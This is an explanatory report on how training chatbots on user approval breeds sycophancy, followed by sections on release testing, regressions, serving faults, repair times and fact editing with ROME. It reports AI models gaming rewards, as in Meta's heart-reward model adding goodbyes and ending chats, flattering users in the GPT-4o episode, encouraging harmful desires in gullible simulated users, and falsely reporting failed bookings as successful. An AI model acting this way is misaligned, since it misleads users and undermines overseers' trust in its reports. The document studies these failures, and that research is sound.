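Users' ratings cost a company almost nothing and come from the people its chatbot should be helping. The company can train a reward model on these ratings, as it does on paid raters' judgments. But users sometimes approve of wrong answers and disapprove of right ones, and training on those ratings reinforces the wrong answers.

### Why approval and accuracy differ

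Like the hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' study, users often can't check an answer. A cheerful reply that gives the wrong opening year for the museum, 1987, may get as many thumbs-ups as one that gives the correct year, 1978. Users also dislike some correct answers. Someone who insists that the museum opened in 1968 may give the chatbot a thumbs-down for politely disagreeing.

A rating also records only how the user felt when giving it. A traveler may give a chatbot a high rating for booking a flight, then discover at the airport that there was no booking.

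Training on such reactions can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or good advice. The chatbot should still agree with users who are right, such as the one who says 1978. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate, meaning that the user's claim called for a correction, a caveat or some resistance.

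People may even prefer answers that cloud their judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic one gave 25% higher ratings of how right they were and 10% lower ratings of how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and trusted it more.

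Nobody could check who was at fault in these conflicts. But Cheng and colleagues also gave 804 people written scenarios in which an online community had judged one person to be in the wrong. Sycophantic answers affected people's judgments more in these scenarios, and people again rated those answers 9% higher.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has tested approval as a reward on live users of its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

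Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a million ordinary examples would have contained about a thousand messages with hearts. The researchers added more of these messages to bring their share of the training data to 10%.

They then checked whether the reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. It scored ten versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers compared the average scores with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a good argument for using such signals to estimate, before a release, whether users will like the new version better.

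However, the score measures little besides tone. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they recommend using it only alongside separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety. They had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts.

The next experiment trained three versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight of the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each training prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score.

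| Result | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions in a live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Since hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounted to about 280 more hearts per million prompts, and the 9.7% increase to about 97, with a margin of error from 7 to 187.

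The answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped.

People often give a heart as they leave a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model therefore learned to add closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one, it answered each of several gibberish messages with a goodbye. This is reward hacking, raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

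Han and colleagues gave no separate accuracy score for the three versions, so the experiment does not show whether earning more hearts led to more false statements. But a reward model that barely distinguishes fact from error would do little to stop a chatbot from giving a friendly answer with the wrong year for the museum.

### How training magnifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user makes a false claim and the model agrees with it with probability p before training. RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and divides by Z, so the probability of agreeing changes by

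p(1 − p)(A − C) / Z.

A is the average of e^(r/β) over answers that agree with the user, and C is the same average over answers that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common if A is larger than C.

Suppose the chatbot accepts a user's claim of 1968 in 40% of cases. Agreeing answers get a reward of 0.5, correcting answers get 0.2, and β is 0.5. Then A is 2.72 and C is 1.49, and training raises the share of agreeing answers to 55%. The same rewards change a model much less if it already resists false claims. If the chatbot had agreed only 1% of the time, training would have raised the share to 1.8%.

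Training can increase agreement even if correcting answers earn more reward on average. Suppose every correcting answer now earns 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 5% charm users and earn 2. Agreeing answers therefore earn 0.1 on average. If β is 1, training lowers their share of all answers from 40% to 35%. If β is 0.5, training favors the highest-reward answers more strongly, and the share rises from 40% to 47%.

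Doubling a reward's weight has the same effect in this formula as halving β. A reward that seems harmless at a low weight can therefore cause trouble at a higher one. At Meta, the repeated goodbyes appeared only at the higher weight.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a correct one. For each question, the reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the rest.

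### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward based on users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because such ratings can favor agreeable answers.

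The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' apparent approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

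The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please users would do well in both the training and the test.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

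OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

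OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company graded answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the standard model, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose both the training reward and the tests, so a form of sycophancy that its graders overlook could remain after training and go undetected in the tests.

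Clinicians helped OpenAI prepare an October 2025 update for conversations with people in distress. The update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

By September 2026, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra as part of its precautions against the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The tests could block a model before the company's own staff used it. They don't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a model only for being too flattering. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of how models handle emotional reliance in users under 18.

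Other developers' models vary widely in how often they reverse their stance. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models and found rates from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for the small open model Mistral-7B. Models with higher scores on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, tended to be less sycophantic, so popular models may win votes mainly because they are more capable.

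### When only a few users reward harm

High average ratings can hide serious harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated the cycle of conversations and KTO training several times.

In one experiment, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as taking drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a few, whom the researchers had described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. It could still identify them when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

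In another experiment, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but the users couldn't see the error. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When an LLM judge removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about success but began talking users out of their trips. For the therapy chatbot, the researchers added safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even without the added examples, those tests often failed to detect the harm.

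The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful answers would earn good ratings. Their results show that training can teach a model to single out users who reward such answers, but they don't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

More recent models also treat users differently depending on how open to disagreement they seem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

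When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles were invented, and real memory features may supply vaguer or less relevant details. However, OpenAI has also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse.

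### Are people's preferences the main cause?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that people's preferences explain less of the problem than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human judgments. In one, Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. Much of this preference for agreement appeared when the user was right.

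When users made false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. For such claims in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from people in five countries to study differences in values, raters chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points. A company's choice of raters, prompts and instructions can therefore determine whether its data rewards sycophancy.

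Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at every stage of their training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine pairings of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In Tülu 3, for example, a score for excessive validation and similar habits rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during fine-tuning, then fell to 73.7% during preference training.

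Despite these findings, users' ratings may still have contributed to the GPT-4o episode. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied people's choices without training a model on them. Yang and colleagues trained models with between 3 and 8 billion weights on published datasets, not on the reactions of a chatbot's own users. Larger models also wrote many of the example answers and may have passed on sycophancy from their own preference training.

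### Remedies and their limits

A company can give approval a small weight, so that it matters mostly when answers score about the same on other rewards. At a weight of 0.1, Meta's model gained hearts and lost little helpfulness, but the share of its answers containing "bye" still nearly tripled. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. This might keep "bye" in answers to users who are leaving and remove it from others, but they left the idea for later work.

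**Separate rewards for accuracy.** If software checks the museum's date, a charming answer that gives 1987 earns nothing for accuracy. Such checks work only for questions with known answers, which excludes most personal advice. They also don't necessarily teach a model to disagree with people. In Yang and colleagues' study, the model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time before its final stage of training, which used rewards from automatic checks, and 94% afterward. No other stage raised its agreement as much. The same kind of training raised Tülu 3's agreement by only 1.5 points.

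A more direct approach is to penalize agreement with false claims. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

β ln(A / C),

or zero if C is larger than A. In the first example about 1968, the penalty is 0.3, exactly the advantage in reward that agreeing answers had. To apply it, software must recognize both that the user's claim is false and that the answer endorses it. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model may learn to agree in ways the software misses.

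Removing sycophantic examples from the training data may not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can become sycophantic from comparisons between other models' answers, even when no single example contains sycophantic agreement. Filtering helped only when it removed a large part of the data.

Replacing users with an LLM judge can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities they had picked as likely to cause trouble. The rules for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". After training on the 20 sets of rules, a small model agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favored the opposite qualities.

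**Delayed ratings.** Asking for a rating later would help when users have learned the truth by then. The traveler with no flight would rate the chatbot very differently at the airport, and a tourist might see the museum's real opening date on a plaque. But many users never learn that an answer was wrong, and those who enjoy flattery may keep coming back. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again. Han and colleagues also note that long-term measures such as return visits are harder to predict from a single answer, because people stay or leave for many other reasons.

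A sycophancy test gives a company a reason to hold back a model that users like. OpenAI didn't have one in April 2025. Such a test has to cover the situations in which the model learned to please people. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot behaved well with 98% of users, so a test that averaged over all users would have almost entirely missed its bad behavior with the rest. They recommend inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of conversations used in training. Outside testers usually can't do this because only the developer has those conversations.

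## How is an updated model tested and released, and how long does a fix take?

Suppose the company has trained on the museum's correct date, and the new model usually answers 1978. Users will keep getting 1987 until the company tests and releases the new model. The last round of training may have taken only a day or two. Testing and release often take longer, but in the best documented cases engineers spent the most time earlier, working out what was causing the complaints.

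### From candidate to release

OpenAI gave the fullest account of its release process in 2025, after withdrawing the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Its engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in a single candidate model. The description below combines OpenAI's account with what other sources report about later stages.

1. Software tests the candidate on mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness.
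2. Experienced staff talk to it at length and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. OpenAI calls these trials "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests mainly check whether malicious users could get harmful help. OpenAI also tests answers about suicide and health. For its most capable models, it looks for dangerous abilities and has people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.
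4. A small number of users get the candidate in an A/B test. OpenAI compares their ratings, their choices between two answers and their patterns of use.
5. The company releases the new version in stages. GPT-6 Astra went first to customers in the Daybreak program, on September 3, 2026, with ordinary subscribers to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).
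6. Staff watch early usage and feedback, and restore the old version if something is wrong.

Testing changes separately does not show how they work together. Ten changes make 45 pairs, and any pair could cause a problem that neither change causes alone. Testing a model with all ten changes can reveal such a problem, but not which changes caused it.

In early 2025, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. A bad result did not directly block a launch, so OpenAI could have released a version that got more facts wrong if it did well otherwise. OpenAI later promised to let behavior problems, including hallucination, block a release.

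These steps would probably miss a wrong date for one small museum unless the company had added a test based on the complaint. Even then, one failure among thousands of questions is unlikely to delay a release.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Training that corrects one answer can make another one wrong. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a question that the old version of a model answers correctly and the new version answers wrongly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for negative flips in updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

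In Sheng and Lu's count of problems from HumanEval, a programming test, the old versions solved between 43 and 125. Each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them.

Average scores hide these losses, because

change in accuracy = share of answers repaired − share of answers spoiled.

An update that corrects 12% of all answers and makes 2% wrong that were right before raises accuracy by ten percentage points. An update that corrects 30% and makes 20% wrong has the same gain, but its users will notice far more new mistakes.

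Fine-tuning can also break more answers than it fixes. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), it lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.2% to 39.7%. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems, about a fifth of those it had previously got right, so it must have gone from wrong to right on only about 2.6%.

Some answers flip from right to wrong by chance. A model that guesses on every question with four options gets about 25% right, and if it guesses again, about 75% of those answers turn wrong. About 19% of all answers therefore flip from right to wrong even though the model has forgotten nothing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for these chance flips when measuring forgetting.

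Testing only with factual questions also misses some of the damage to a model's abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) examined models after post-training on legal and medical material and found that robustness and default behavior suffered most. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting in every group of abilities the study measured, while DPO caused little.

Companies release models with known regressions when the overall result is better. Anthropic (2026) reports several for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On factual questions about 41 subjects, it declined to answer less often than Sonnet 5 and gave more right answers, but also slightly more wrong ones. It was also less likely to stick to what it believed under pressure from a user or its instructions to say something else. It did better than Sonnet 5 on most of Anthropic's other honesty tests.

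Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that sets a limit, which can be zero, on the negative flip rate and approximates that limit by also training the new model to match the old one's outputs. This needs care when the old model is wrong. Applied to the museum question, the method would train the new model to keep answering 1987.

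Developers can also keep the old model running, at extra cost, and send it the questions that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested several ways to identify these questions, and none worked best on every kind of task. Low confidence from the new model was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often.

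### The system prompt as a quick fix

A company can change the system prompt without retraining the model, so this is usually the first fix it tries. OpenAI did this within hours of deciding that GPT-4o had become too flattering, and again when GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins. In the second case, OpenAI instructed the model not to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" while programming unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*.

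OpenAI even published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back.

A prompt can also make up for a regression, but only in the app that uses it. Without added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views in 41.4% of Anthropic's tests, compared with 45.7% for Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's own app, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness, the rates were 60.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 52.9% for Sonnet 5.

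The model reads the system prompt in every conversation, so a new line in it can do as much unintended harm as new training. In April 2026, Anthropic wanted to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy in Claude Code, its coding agent. The company added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the word limits had lowered the performance of both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 by 3%. Anthropic had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems, so the limits may have prevented some useful work.

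Instructing the model to look up every date would probably correct the museum's opening year, but it would also slow down every conversation about a date the model already knew.

### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a wave of complaints to the software that runs the company's models.

The longest-lasting fault began on August 5, 2025, when the software started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window. On August 29, a routine change to how it spread work across servers sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code's users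 had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. The fix reached all of the company's own platforms by September 16, but the rollout to customers who used Claude through Amazon was still under way.

A separate fault began on August 25 and sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change that caused it on September 2. Opus 4.1 had problems for a shorter time, 56.5 hours, before Anthropic restored the earlier software, according to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

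The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most probable token. The bug arose because parts of the system calculated with different precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025, engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A chatbot with such a fault could give the wrong year for the museum even if its weights gave 1978 a high probability.

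Anthropic reversed this change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

### Six weeks of complaints in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained about its quality for about six weeks. The problems they reported varied widely depending on when they used it and which features they used, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

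| Change | Start | End | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Shorter waits, but answers that seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | Forgetful and repetitive behavior |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | 3% lower score on one test |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Opus 4.6's default reasoning setting because its reasoning sometimes took so long that the app seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. The company restored the higher default after more customers objected.

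Old reasoning was meant to be deleted once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug went unnoticed in reviews by people and software, in several kinds of automated test and in use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later gave its models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

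The model's weights did not cause the problems in either year, so retraining would not have helped. A newly trained model could have had the same problems on the same servers or in the same version of Claude Code.

### Why the faults were hard to find

Both times, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones. A chatbot always gets some complaints, and a fault that affects few requests adds only a few more. Suppose users normally dislike 0.16% of conversations, the rate that Hong and colleagues found, and are ten times as likely to dislike one that goes to the wrong server. The overall rate rises to only 0.17% if the fault affects 0.8% of conversations, but to 0.39% if it affects 16%.

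Rare faults are also hard to detect with tests. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that normally gets 80% right will typically score about 1.3 points above or below that by chance. If 0.8% of the questions went to faulty servers and the model failed them all, its score would drop by only 0.64 points. Each test would need about 31,000 questions for that drop to be twice the typical chance difference between two scores. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which made the faults even harder to measure.

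Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. If someone complained on social media without pressing the thumbs-down button, the engineers might therefore have had no conversation to examine. The rules protect users, but they also make a specific report with an example more useful.

Staff may also use a different version of the product from the public. During its Codex investigation in October 2025, OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup. It also removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes. Tibo reported that the team found several small problems and no large one.

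That investigation missed at least one problem, according to johnzfitch, the user who reported it. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user traces the problem to a security step that ran whenever Codex started, beginning with a release on October 1, 2025. The user posted the cause and a way to reproduce it on January 8, 2026, 99 days after that release, and says OpenAI fixed it the next day.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve real users. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and did not affect the underlying servers, so those checks could easily have missed them. The company has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on each model before every change to its system prompt. It will also test changes that might make the model less capable for longer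 and release them gradually.

### How long each repair takes

An outage is much easier to spot than a slight decline in quality. When Claude Fable 5 began returning errors on July 21, 2026, Anthropic identified the cause within nine minutes of its first public notice and declared the problem solved after 48 minutes (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across Fable 5*, 2026). The other times in the table range from hours to months.

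| Kind of change | Example | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Flattery in GPT-4o | The same day OpenAI recognized the problem | OpenAI |
| Removal of a system prompt line | Word limits in Claude Code | 4 days after its introduction | Anthropic |
| Return to earlier weights | GPT-4o | About 24 hours from the start of the rollback | OpenAI |
| Return to earlier server software | Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.5 hours from the start of the fault | Willison |
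| Repair of server routing | Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 days from the start of the fault, plus 12 to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms | Anthropic |
| One reinforcement learning run | Meta's experiment with hearts | 1 to 2 days on 256 H100 chips | Han and colleagues |
| Post-trained update | GPT-4o, May 2024 to April 2025 | One about every 10 weeks | OpenAI |
| Discovery of a cause in the training | Goblins in ChatGPT | About 4 months after the first check | OpenAI |
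| New model with newer training data | Claude and GPT models | About 2 to 6 months from knowledge cutoff to release | Anthropic and OpenAI |

These times start from different points, so they can't be added up. Ten weeks, for example, is the average time between GPT-4o updates. A complaint that arrived just after OpenAI had chosen the candidate for one update would have had to wait for the next.

Meta's run used 6,000 to 12,000 chip-hours to train a model with 70 billion weights. This figure excludes the time to collect reactions, train the reward model and run the A/B test. A company can shorten the whole cycle by updating one product continuously. The makers of the coding tool Cursor reduced theirs to about five hours this way.

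### From knowledge cutoff to release

The museum's date could also be corrected by chance, if the museum fixes its website and the company includes the new page in its next training data. The delay then depends on the knowledge cutoff. The cutoffs and release dates in the next table come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, *Claude Opus 5*, *Claude Fable 5* and *Release notes* (2026), the other Anthropic pages already named, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's release date comes from Constellation Research, and Fable 5.2's comes from the research group Epoch AI. The last column counts from the end of the cutoff month.

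| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | April 16, 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Just under 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 (selected customers) | 4 months |
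| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 months |

A model may know little about the last few months before its training data ends. For Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, Anthropic lists training data up to August 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to May. One likely reason is that people keep writing about events for months after they happen, so recent events appear less often in the training text. For Opus 5, Anthropic lists the same date for both.

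### What faster releases leave unchanged

New model versions came out quickly in 2026. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and took 14 months to follow it with Opus 4, but it released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 between February and September 2026. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. The speedup is smaller for post-training alone, since OpenAI was already updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks in 2024 and 2025.

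A new release does not always bring newer knowledge. Suppose the museum had corrected its website on February 1, 2026, just after the cutoff for Opus 4.7. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 over the next few months, but neither could have learned from the corrected page. The first model in the table that could have was Opus 5, released almost six months after the correction.

Faster releases don't help a company understand a complaint sooner. OpenAI measured the rise in goblin mentions in November 2025 but did not find the cause until about March 2026, too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. Frequent releases can make a cause harder to find, because more changes happen around the time complaints begin.

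Some users stay on old versions because app developers often keep the model they have tested. Willison notes that Anthropic does not change a released model's weights without giving the model a new version number. Anthropic has also promised not to retire Fable 5 before June 9, 2027, so a travel app that stays with it could keep giving tourists the wrong date until then, unless its developer supplies the right one another way.

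## Can one wrong fact be corrected without retraining the model?

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a single fact by adjusting a small part of a model's weights. One early method, ROME, takes about four seconds per fact, far less than the weeks or months between releases. An edit can usually get a model to say that the museum opened in 1978, but it is much less reliable at changing answers that depend on that date. Thousands of edits can also ruin a model.

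### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers that matter most when GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact.

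1. They gave the model text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states as it predicted "Seattle".
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one of the recorded states, to see which of them brought "Seattle" back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from feed-forward networks. The researchers concluded that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

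This does not mean that each fact has its own location in the model. Several layers contribute to the answer, and the same weights are also used for other subjects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the layers identified in this way are not always the best ones to edit. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 160 locations in Llama-3-8B and found that training almost any of them on 1,000 facts made the model give the new answers. A successful edit to a layer therefore doesn't show that the old answer was stored there, since the edit may only override it.

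### How ROME and MEMIT work

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats a matrix W in one feed-forward network as a store of keys and values. A key is a vector that represents a subject. Multiplying the key by W gives a value, another vector that encodes what the model recalls about that subject. To correct the museum's date, ROME would take three steps.

1. **Find the key, k.** Software runs the model on short random texts that end with the museum's name and averages the layer's internal state at the last token.
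2. **Find the new value, v.** Software searches for a vector that makes the model complete "The museum opened in" with 1978 when it replaces the network's usual output. The search also tries to preserve the model's predictions after "The museum is a", so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the museum is.
3. **Change the matrix** so that k now produces v:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

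Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that normally occur in this layer. Using its inverse reduces the edit's effect on other subjects. Without C, the change would be (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖², which has the same form as the ΔW that represents a correction in the context window, except that ΔW is temporary and ROME's change is permanent.

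The edit also moves the value of any other subject whose key, q, overlaps with k. The size of that movement, as a share of the museum's own, is

(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

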